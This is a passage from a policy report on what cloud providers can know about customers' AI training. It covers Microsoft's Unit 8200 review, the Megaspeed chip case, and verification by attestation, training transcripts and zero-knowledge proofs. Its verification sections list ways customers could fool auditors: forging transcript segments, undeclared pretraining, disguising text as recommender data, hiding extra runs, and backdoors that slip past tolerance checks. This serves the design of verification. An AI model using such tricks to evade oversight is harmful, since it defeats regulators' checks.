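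After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had stopped providing some services to a unit of the defence ministry. Smith stressed that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content at any point. The reviewers had instead examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records contained evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions for both.

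Records like these show who stored how much data and where, but not what the files contained. A large storage bill in the Netherlands would look the same if the ministry were backing up payroll records. The reporters learned the purpose from their sources, and Microsoft's records then made the sources' account more believable. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian for a report based partly on people with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

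Microsoft therefore based its decision on the purpose of the ministry's use, without ever confirming that purpose from the data. According to Microsoft's final report on the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A provider that can't establish what a customer is doing can still ask for an explanation, and stop the service if the answer is unconvincing.

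Reviewers examined company documents in both reviews but found the evidence only in the second. The storage in the Netherlands can't all have appeared between May and August, so Microsoft's financial records probably contained some of the relevant figures during the first review too, but by August the reviewers had a precise allegation to check.

#### Whether the files were encrypted

Neither Microsoft's statements nor +972 Magazine mentions encryption of the recordings. Microsoft's spokesperson said that Unit 8200 had tested Azure's data security protections, so the unit may well have used some of them. But in 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry worried that foreign lawsuits could force cloud companies to hand over the stored data. That worry makes most sense if the companies could read the data, though the ministry may not have considered who would hold the encryption keys.

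Encryption would not have affected the review. If Unit 8200 had encrypted every recording with keys that only it held, Microsoft would still have had the invoices, emails and chat messages, which were all its reviewers read. Encryption would have mattered more for the AI services that Microsoft sells the ministry. Language translation, for example, ordinarily requires readable text.

#### What happened afterwards

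Covington finished its work after the September announcement, and its factual findings did not change. Microsoft's final report lists five follow-up measures: stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, closer management of security clearances outside the United States, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for employees, and a channel where they can report concerns, anonymously if they wish. Microsoft is trying to learn more from its own staff, and none of the measures involves inspecting customers' content or monitoring their workloads.

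An employee who holds a foreign government's security clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell the people at headquarters who decide about the contract. The measure on clearances addresses this problem.

*Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, suggests that communication between the Israeli office and headquarters had gone wrong. It reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into whether local managers had been fully open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. The article relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to respond to it.

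The Institute for Human Rights and Business points out in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that journalism and the legal review that followed prompted Microsoft to act, rather than internal criticism or whistle-blowing. That is true of the company's own channels, but the journalists relied on leaked documents and on sources who included Microsoft insiders, so people inside the company did raise the alarm with reporters. In December 2025, shareholders voted down a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

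The ministry probably continued to store the data after Microsoft's decision ended the company's role in storing it. Microsoft's final report cites press accounts that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

### Chinese customers and chips in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed's case involves enough chips to matter for training. Alice Huang founded the company in Singapore in 2023. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that Megaspeed won NVIDIA's approval within four days and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Four days gave NVIDIA little time to find out who owned the new company and whom it intended to serve.

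Reuters has since reviewed records of 110 contract approvals inside Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. They include US$13.3 billion in contracts for NVIDIA hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest transactions involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Two entries, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, amended an existing agreement to supply computing power from overseas data centres.

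Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests whole racks rather than single servers. Even if each of the 440 systems held only eight chips as fast as a B200, they would total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. Megaspeed had the customer's name and an exact count of systems. If the rule had applied then, applying it would have required little more than that information and the name of Apex's parent.

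The records don't show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies logged in remotely. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so the end user could be one of its customers. In that case, Megaspeed would have had to rely on Alibaba to learn why that customer was training a model.

#### Ownership on the public register

Official records documented part of the link between Alibaba and Megaspeed. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024, giving Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The arrangement was still active in Malaysian records on 11 November 2026. Apex's registered address is a building that Alibaba and its online shopping unit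 lease.

In May 2026 the research firm Culper drew attention to the connection and alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases with billions of dollars sent through Apex. Culper stood to profit if NVIDIA's share price fell, so its allegation deserves some caution, but the evidence for the pledge doesn't depend on Culper.

Who ultimately owns Megaspeed is less clear. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that uses trade and company records, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, the 2023 export rules would have required a licence for NVIDIA's sales to it, regardless of how Megaspeed's customers used the chips.

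#### Lawful rental or smuggling

Much of the coverage conflates two accusations. The first is that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies. Thairath Online notes that US rules permitted this as long as the chips stayed outside China, while Reuters more cautiously describes such arrangements as not fully covered by the earlier rules. If the rules did permit it, Megaspeed would not have needed a licence, however much it knew about Alibaba's models, unless it knew of a forbidden military or weapons use.

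The second accusation is that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The next month, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November.

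Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it says that six months of inspections by US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA found no evidence of illicit transfers. NVIDIA has said it investigated and debunked the claims. But NVIDIA sold the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang, so its assurance is weak evidence. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba calls the blacklisting of Apex "erroneous" and also denies any diversion.

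The evidence on the other side is suggestive. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* summarises a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than NVIDIA saw when it checked the data centres. The later Bloomberg story reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, though this alone doesn't show that the chips had passed through Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs.

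Inspectors can settle the smuggling question by counting chips in racks, and customers' encryption can't prevent that. But a provider's chip count is strong evidence about its customers only if the provider is honest, and here the authorities suspect the provider itself. Under the November rule, overseas data centres are to identify their end users, which means relying on companies in Megaspeed's position to check customers who may be paying them billions.

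Megaspeed was itself a tenant of Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge removed it as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. A landlord of this kind normally supplies the building, power and cooling, and need not know who logs in to its tenant's servers. Bridge had a commercial reason to distance itself from Megaspeed because it was trying to raise about $6 billion to expand into Thailand.

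#### Hard drives flown to Malaysia

An earlier case more clearly involves training. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on NVIDIA chips in Malaysian data centres. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes the Malaysian government's attempt to verify this. The government thus learned of the training from a newspaper, as Microsoft's headquarters says it did about the phone calls. The published account does not establish what the data centres knew or whether the drives were encrypted.

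| Case | What the provider knew | How the case came to light | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Customer, amount and place of storage, use of AI services; reportedly that the files were audio | Leaks and interviews, then Microsoft's business records | Microsoft did not open the files, and its local office may not have told headquarters everything |
| Megaspeed and Apex | Customer, number of systems, price | Official investigations, company registers, internal records | Rentals largely lawful; ownership of Megaspeed and whereabouts of some chips disputed |
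| Engineers in Malaysia | Not reported | Newspaper report | Rental probably lawful; workload known only from the press |

### Not looking and being unable to look

Microsoft's contracts forbid customers from using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians, but its privacy commitments prevent it from opening their files to check. Heim and colleagues found similar policies at other cloud companies, large and small. A provider with such terms may learn that a customer has broken a rule about purpose only if somebody reports it.

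Providers have good reasons for this arrangement, since a hospital or a bank would hesitate to rent from a company that opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But privacy is also a selling point, and Smith openly mentions its "business value". A provider can also profit from not knowing what its customers do. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that its work with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to documents +972 Magazine describes. A provider's claim that it should not or cannot monitor its customers therefore deserves the same scepticism as any other company's claim about a rule that would reduce its revenue.

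Contracts may also limit how a provider can act on what it learns. Globes reports that people in the industry believe Amazon and Google, which won Israel's main government cloud contract in 2021, accepted terms that make it difficult for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, they might have had to continue a service that Microsoft could stop.

Smith writes that Microsoft "could not access" certain information, but the reason he gives is a commitment to the customer. Microsoft's May statement also describes things the company is actually unable to see. It has no view of software that customers run on their own servers, or of the defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds, whether or not any of it is encrypted.

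A valid court order to look at a customer's data usually overrides a provider's privacy promise, but a provider that has never held the customer's keys can hand over only encrypted files.

A provider can also choose to make itself unable to see customers' data by selling confidential computing. This replaces a promise not to look, which the provider could break, with hardware meant to stop it from looking. Customers are better protected, and the next time a newspaper asks what is on the provider's servers, the provider can truthfully answer that it has no way of knowing. It will still have its invoices and emails, however, and in Microsoft's case those were enough to act on.

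### Cases that nobody finds

All these cases became public because someone talked to a reporter, leaked documents or moved a large number of chips. A customer that trained a model for a forbidden purpose, paid its bills and told nobody would not appear among them. The lack of such customers in the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Physical chips are hard to count from public records. Apart from Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because it could count only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. Renting a chip creates no customs record, so rentals should be even harder for outsiders to find.

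The cases are also too old to reveal much about confidential training. Unit 8200's project dates from 2021, and the Megaspeed contracts that Reuters examined are from 2024 and 2025. Cloud providers were still selling confidential H100s one at a time in September 2025, so a customer could hardly have used them to hide a large training run from its provider.

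## Proving facts about a run without revealing it

A customer that encrypts a training run can still prove particular facts about it to its provider or a regulator. The customer can have an agreed program check the run inside isolated hardware, let an auditor repeat parts of it, or produce a mathematical proof that the run followed a stated procedure. The hardware check slows training the least. Mathematical proofs have so far covered only small models and the fine-tuning of larger ones. All three methods can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but none can show what the customer will use the model for.

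Suppose the example customer is the Shanghai company that relies on the November 2026 rule's exception for recommender systems. It has sealed its data and code, and it tells the provider: "this run trained a recommender on this committed dataset". To accept this, the provider has to be sure of four things:

- the dataset is the one the customer committed to;
- the model is a recommender;
- training that model on that dataset produced the final weights;
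- the 1,024 chips did nothing else of importance in the 90 days.

To commit to a dataset, the customer adds a long random number to it, hashes the two together, and publishes the hash. The customer can't swap the data later, because nobody knows a feasible way to find a second dataset with the same hash. The random number stops anyone from guessing the contents by hashing likely files and comparing. For a large dataset, the customer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. The customer can then reveal a single record and show that it belongs to the committed dataset. With a trillion records, this proof takes about 40 hashes.

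### Attested software

Customers normally use attestation to check the provider's machine. A provider can use it in the same way to check the customer's software:

1. The customer and the provider agree on a checking program. Each builds it from the source code and gets the same fingerprint.
2. The customer starts the program in a confidential virtual machine, and the attestation shows the provider that the fingerprint matches.
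3. The program decrypts the dataset, hashes it and compares the hash with the commitment.
4. The program inspects the data and the model, then runs the training.
5. It releases a signed answer, with the hashes of the dataset and the final weights, and nothing else.

To check the claim that the run trains a recommender, the program could test whether each record consists of a user number, a product number, a time and an action, and whether the model outputs a ranking of products. The provider would learn that the run passed, but not what anyone bought.

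Researchers have built the components of this kind of proof for finished models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that loads a model, a set of test questions and the audit code into isolated hardware, runs the test, and publishes the signed result in a public registry. The prototype tested Llama-3.1, an open language model. The result shows how well the model scored but gives no information about how it was trained.

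Commercial services already use much the same procedure to protect their users. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points to systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil in which the user's app checks an attestation before it sends any data. These systems run models rather than train them, but a program that checks training runs could use the same hardware features.

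The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the result. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasized settings that the fingerprint left out. If the recommender check had a "skip the data test" setting that the fingerprint didn't cover, the customer could turn the test off and still get a valid attestation. Even if the program is present at launch, it may never run, or someone may later alter the software around it.

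### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposed that governments check large training runs using a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data and a series of checkpoints. An inspector with snapshots of a model's weights from a data centre could demand a transcript of the training that produced each one. Shavit took the idea from earlier work on proving who owns a model, and recognised that developers would probably refuse to show an inspector their data and weights.

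Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to test a transcript. With hash commitments, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Before the run, the customer commits to its data, the order of the data and the seed for its random numbers.
2. During the run, it saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data and commits to that too.
3. After the run, the auditor picks some segments at random, and the customer hands over the data and the checkpoints on either side.
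4. The auditor trains from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one.

If W₀ is the earlier checkpoint, W₁ the customer's later one and V the auditor's own result, the error is

|V − W₁| ÷ ½ (|V − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|)

The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance the weights moved. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit.

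Re-running a random sample of segments will probably expose a large fraud but can easily miss a small one. Suppose the example run has 1,000 segments and the customer faked 50 of them. An auditor who re-runs 60 has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one fake. This takes 6% of the run's computing and costs about $265,000. If the customer faked only one segment, the chance falls to 6%.

Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that takes little enough computing to run on every segment. A model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data from the segment immediately before it. An auditor can measure this on a small sample to detect invented checkpoints and segments where the customer left out much of the data. In experiments on GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, the checks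 added as little as 1.3% to the computing used by the original run. The checks are heuristics, and there is no proof that they would catch a cleverer forgery.

A customer can also cheat before the first segment. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on private data before continuing on the agreed dataset. Every segment in the transcript would replay correctly, because the undeclared training is already in the starting weights. A customer that claims to train from scratch should therefore generate its starting weights from a seed it did not choose, and one that fine-tunes a public model should start from weights with a known hash.

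*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that an auditor needs to restrict which programs count as training. Otherwise a customer could write a program that produces the right checkpoints in some other way. For example, the auditor could require the code to have the structure of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. The auditor also has to rule out a transcript that joins segments from different runs.

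#### When two machines disagree

Re-running the training on another machine rarely gives exactly the same weights, even if everyone is honest, because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can be about equally accurate overall and still give very different predictions.

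An auditor can tolerate small differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system that compares gradients, the adjustments to the model computed from each batch of data, and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. But a customer may be able to hide something within that limit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and that statistical checks of a transcript could miss it.

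The alternative is to make every machine produce the same result. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs additions in a fixed order on any hardware. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They also had to fix the rounding conventions, the treatment of numbers very close to zero, the random numbers, and the order of the data, so that none of these depended on the type or number of chips. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the team plans to have many volunteers check different steps.

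Computing in a fixed order is usually slower, but two later results make that less of an obstacle. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that exactly reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, so the customer doesn't have to change its GPU code. It succeeded in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and an auditor using it needs to know only which GPU the customer used. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a 4-bit training method that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, however the customer divides the work among them. An auditor could therefore re-run a segment on chips from a different manufacturer. The method is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

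#### Keeping the transcript private

OPEN-1B's data and weights are public, so the project did not have to keep secrets from its auditors. Choi and colleagues assume an auditor who sees everything and can keep it confidential. The Shanghai company would presumably refuse to give a foreign auditor its customers' purchase records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running segments of the training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the result matched. The customer would still have to submit its code. The paper calls this a major downside between governments, which may guard such code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

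Isolated hardware can do the re-running instead. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for clients who pay a company to fine-tune a model for them. The company records hashes of the intermediate results, and the client then picks some layers and steps to check. Isolated hardware checks the stored data against the hashes, repeats the calculations for those layers and steps, and compares the results. The checked portions are small enough to fit in hardware that could not hold the whole job.

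For the recommender claim, a sealed re-run would show that the committed data and the declared code produced the weights. The auditor can do this months after the original run on a machine it chooses, so a forged attestation from the provider's building wouldn't be enough to fool the auditor. But the re-run doesn't show what else ran on the 1,024 chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for trusted hardware or a trusted auditor. The customer publishes commitments to its dataset and its final weights and then proves a statement of this form:

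"I know a dataset D and weights W that match these two commitments, and running the agreed training procedure on D gives W."

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a method based on decision trees, sets out three requirements. An honest customer must always be able to produce a valid proof. A customer that doesn't have such a dataset and model must have only a negligible chance of producing one. The proof must reveal nothing about the dataset or model beyond the commitments.

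#### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying and adding, so a proof system needs a quick way to check enormous sums. Many use a protocol known as sumcheck. Suppose the customer has four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. It first finds a formula that gives these numbers when x and y are 0 or 1:

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

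The two sides then proceed as follows:

1. The customer adds up over y only, which leaves 8 + x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 8 + 9 = 17, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The formula 8 + x gives 18, so the customer must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 18.
3. The customer sends f(10, y), which is 32y − 7. The verifier gets −7 + 25 = 18, as it should.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, which gives 121. The customer opens its commitment to f at the single point (10, 4), and the value there is indeed 121.

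If the customer had claimed 18, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly disagree with the true one at the verifier's random x, and the customer would have to keep lying until the last check exposed it. Real systems pick from a huge range of numbers, around 2^254 in one case, so a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. Checking the sum of a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds.

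Three more steps make this a usable proof. The customer masks the formulas it sends so they don't leak information. Functions such as softmax don't fit into sums, so the customer proves that each of their input-output pairs appears in a public table. The customer can also take the random choices from a hash instead of a live verifier, which makes the proof a file anyone can check at any time.

#### Models, times and proof sizes

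*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) described an early implementation for logistic regression. *zkDL* (2023) took under a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million weights. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), needed 22 minutes per update for an image network of similar size, but it folds each new proof into the previous one. The customer ends up with a single 1.36-megabyte proof for the entire run, regardless of its length, and a verifier can check it in a tenth of a second.

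Researchers next applied these proofs to fine-tuning language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of training an adapter on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step used one example and took two to four minutes to prove on an A100 GPU, plus three to nine minutes to compute the commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at about a thousand times the length of the training step. It also lists a newer system, VFT, that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs.

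| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One update, 64 examples | 10 million weights | Under 1 s | – | – |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | The whole run so far | 10 million weights, 16 examples per update | 22 min per update | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| ZKAudit, described below | One update, one example | Small recommender | 3–24 s | 4.6 kB | 0.006 s |
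| Liao and colleagues | One adapter step, one example | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 s, plus commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 2–4 s |
| VFT, as listed by Xia and colleagues | One adapter step | Not reported | 17–31 s | – | Under 0.2 s |

Proofs are slow to generate on AI chips because they use large whole numbers, while the fastest parts of the chips are built for low-precision multiplication and sit mostly idle. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, which takes a lot of memory. Xia and colleagues report that one adapter step on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program works through one layer at a time.

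Proofs of inference have become much faster to generate. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that took about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-weight model, and a recent one from Attestable that takes 0.019 seconds for a 31-billion-weight model on a single H100. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and the second comes from the company's own blog, but a twentyfold speedup on a larger model suggests training proofs may have room to improve too.

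#### The recommender claim, proved

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a real proof of the Shanghai company's claim. Its system, ZKAudit, proved training steps for a small recommender on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. The training set has 900,188 ratings by 6,040 users. The trainer commits to the data, takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, proves each update, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. The trainer can later prove further facts about the same data and weights, such as whether the recommender ranks a certain film suspiciously low.

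At the precision that matched ordinary training, one example took 10.5 seconds to prove. One pass over all 900,000 ratings would take one machine about 109 days if the trainer proved them one by one. The researchers estimated $8,456 for an audit that needs the proof of training twice, so proving the training once would cost about $4,200. That is affordable for a dataset of this size, but at the same rate a retailer with a trillion recorded clicks would need more than 300,000 machine-years.

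Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and weights but not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) treats this as a drawback, since the procedure is often a trade secret. Revealing the procedure helps with the recommender exception, because the provider learns the model's architecture for certain. The proof therefore covers the first three parts of the claim, unless language models also use that architecture.

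Proof systems also use whole numbers, so the proof describes a rounded version of training. A customer therefore has to train in the proof's number format or prove something slightly different from what its GPUs did. In the ZKAudit tests on three image datasets, training in the proof's format lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced proofs in which both sides may calculate approximately. The result is theoretical, without an implementation for training.

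Whoever produces the proof needs the data and weights in readable form. The Shanghai company would therefore have to generate the proof on its own machines or inside isolated hardware. An error or attack there could expose the data, but it couldn't make a false proof pass verification.

#### Proving the result instead of the run

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The customer commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the customer can't prepare the model for them. The customer then proves the committed model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, no matter how long the training had lasted.

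The Shanghai company could use this kind of test to prove that its model predicts purchases well. The provider would then know that the model works as a recommender, but not what data it was trained on or whether it can do other things.

### What the committed data is for

A hash identifies a dataset without describing it. If the Shanghai company proves that it trained its model on the dataset with a certain hash, someone still has to find out what that dataset contains, either by inspecting it or by relying on a program that does.

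Such a program can check the form of the data more easily than its meaning. A file of user numbers, product numbers and times looks like shopping records. But a customer could number all the words in a language, put those numbers in the product column, and treat each document as a "user" whose "purchases" are its words. An architecture that predicts the next purchase from the earlier ones would then learn to predict the next word. The proof would still be valid, and the records would still have the right columns. The program might detect statistics that are unusual for a shop, or compare a sample with sales records from an independent source, but somebody has to think of these tests in advance.

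Whether a system counts as "commercial" depends on whom it serves, and even genuine recommendation data doesn't show that. A security service could use the same columns, with officers as users and suspects as products.

The hash of the final weights may help after training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a possible rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. If the Shanghai company later ran its model on rented chips, the provider could use the hash to check that the weights matched those from the declared run. This would catch a company that proved facts about one model's training and then deployed another model, but not if it ran that model on its own machines.

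### Privacy and oversight at once

Supporters of these tools say they avoid the choice between privacy and oversight, which Gloria Z calls "perhaps a false dichotomy". A provider like Microsoft, whose privacy commitments keep it from opening customers' files, could receive the answer to one agreed question without breaking those commitments. The customer reveals much less than in an ordinary inspection, and a regulator can check the answer without relying on the provider's word. A zero-knowledge proof or a committed transcript also remains after the rental ends, while the readable data is gone by day 91.

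Companies already pay for confidential computing to protect their secrets, so a checking program would use equipment they have bought anyway. This commercial argument is stronger for attested software than for zero-knowledge proofs, which few companies would need unless someone asked for them.

A provider could use the known attacks on isolated hardware to read a customer's data, but such attacks could also help anyone who would gain from giving a regulator a false answer. A customer with a stolen attestation key, for example, could sign "this is a recommender" for any run. An honest provider can make this much harder by accepting reports only from processors in its own racks, which the customer can't physically access. If the provider is complicit, as US authorities suspect Megaspeed was in chip smuggling, an attestation from its building is weak evidence. A regulator would then do better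 with a re-run on its own hardware or a zero-knowledge proof.

Some customers also have reason to distrust the chip makers. Gloria Z argues that parties to an international treaty probably couldn't accept hardware whose vendors are all in one country. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and the customers that need the recommender exception are mostly Chinese. These customers would have to believe that the US government can't get at their data through these companies.

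Zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the example run because a thousandfold overhead would keep the same chips busy for centuries. But they are already feasible for some small fine-tuning jobs, where the training data is most informative about a model's purpose. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, proving 10,000 adapter steps would take one GPU 14 to 29 days, and up to 64 more days if it had to recompute the commitments at every step. The customer could split the work across several GPUs.

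#### Runs that nobody declares

A valid proof about one run doesn't rule out another. The Shanghai company could train a small recommender in an afternoon, prove every step of it, and use the other 89 days to train a language model. The provider can compare the arithmetic in the proven run with the chip-hours it billed, but it can only roughly estimate how much computation the chips did. If the proven run accounts for 20% of the chips' full capacity and they could have reached 60%, about 3 × 10^24 operations remain unexplained, which is more than the language model in the original example would take.

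Attested software can close this gap within a rental if the provider is honest. The provider decides which virtual machines get its chips, so it can require all 128 servers to run the checking program throughout. A dishonest provider could start a second virtual machine without telling the auditor. Gloria Z estimates that in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% of capacity would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Neither arrangement reveals a run at another provider.

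#### Who writes the checking program

The export rule describes a recommender in a sentence, but a program needs an exact test. A test that requires tables of users and products will reject recommenders built like language models, while a test that accepts those recommenders may also accept language models. Whoever writes the program therefore decides in practice how far the exception reaches, and the customer, the provider and the regulator would each set a different limit.

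Each party also has reason to distrust a program written by another. A regulator would suspect that the customer's program is too lenient. The customer would worry that the regulator's program leaks data, since it reads everything and could hide information in its signed answer. Publishing the source code lets both sides look for such flaws, but it also shows a dishonest customer exactly which tests its data has to pass.

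The training code is harder to publish because it may contain trade secrets. The checking program can treat it as secret input, but then only the program checks it. Engineers also change their code during a run to fix faults or adjust settings. If the agreed fingerprint includes the training code, each change needs a new review while 1,024 rented chips sit idle, which costs about $49,000 a day.

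## Liability for what a provider cannot see, and proposals for changing the rules

Under the US export rules on AI training and remote access, a provider is generally liable for an unlawful rental only if it had "knowledge" of the facts that made it unlawful. Knowledge legally includes strongly suspecting the truth and avoiding finding out. Encryption therefore protects a provider that had no reason for suspicion much better than one that did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these rules, appears not to have treated encryption or confidential computing as evidence of knowledge in any published case, so lawyers have to argue from the definition of knowledge, the bureau's guidance and cases about other exports.

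### What counts as knowledge

A company knows a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

Avoidance is thus evidence of knowledge rather than a separate offence. Suppose a provider has 200 customers in confidential mode and believes, from press reports, that one or two of them are training models for a foreign military. The probability for any one customer is at most 1%, which is not high. If the provider then finds that one customer shares an address with a blacklisted company, the probability for that customer rises sharply, and a decision not to look further starts to count against the provider.

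The definition's wording dates from 1996. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the phrase "high probability", but the definition that lawyers quoted in 2025 still included that phrase. A provider can therefore argue that it didn't have knowledge merely because a more careful competitor would have guessed the truth. This argument is limited because the definition also counts "reason to know" as knowledge.

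BIS has begun to use the whole definition. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on what an exporter had reason to know, not just what it actually knew, and calls this an escalation. US foreign bribery law has used the same standard since 1988, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement points out, mainly against companies whose agents pay bribes for them. A cloud provider that sells through a reseller is in a similar position, since it can profit from a customer it has never met.

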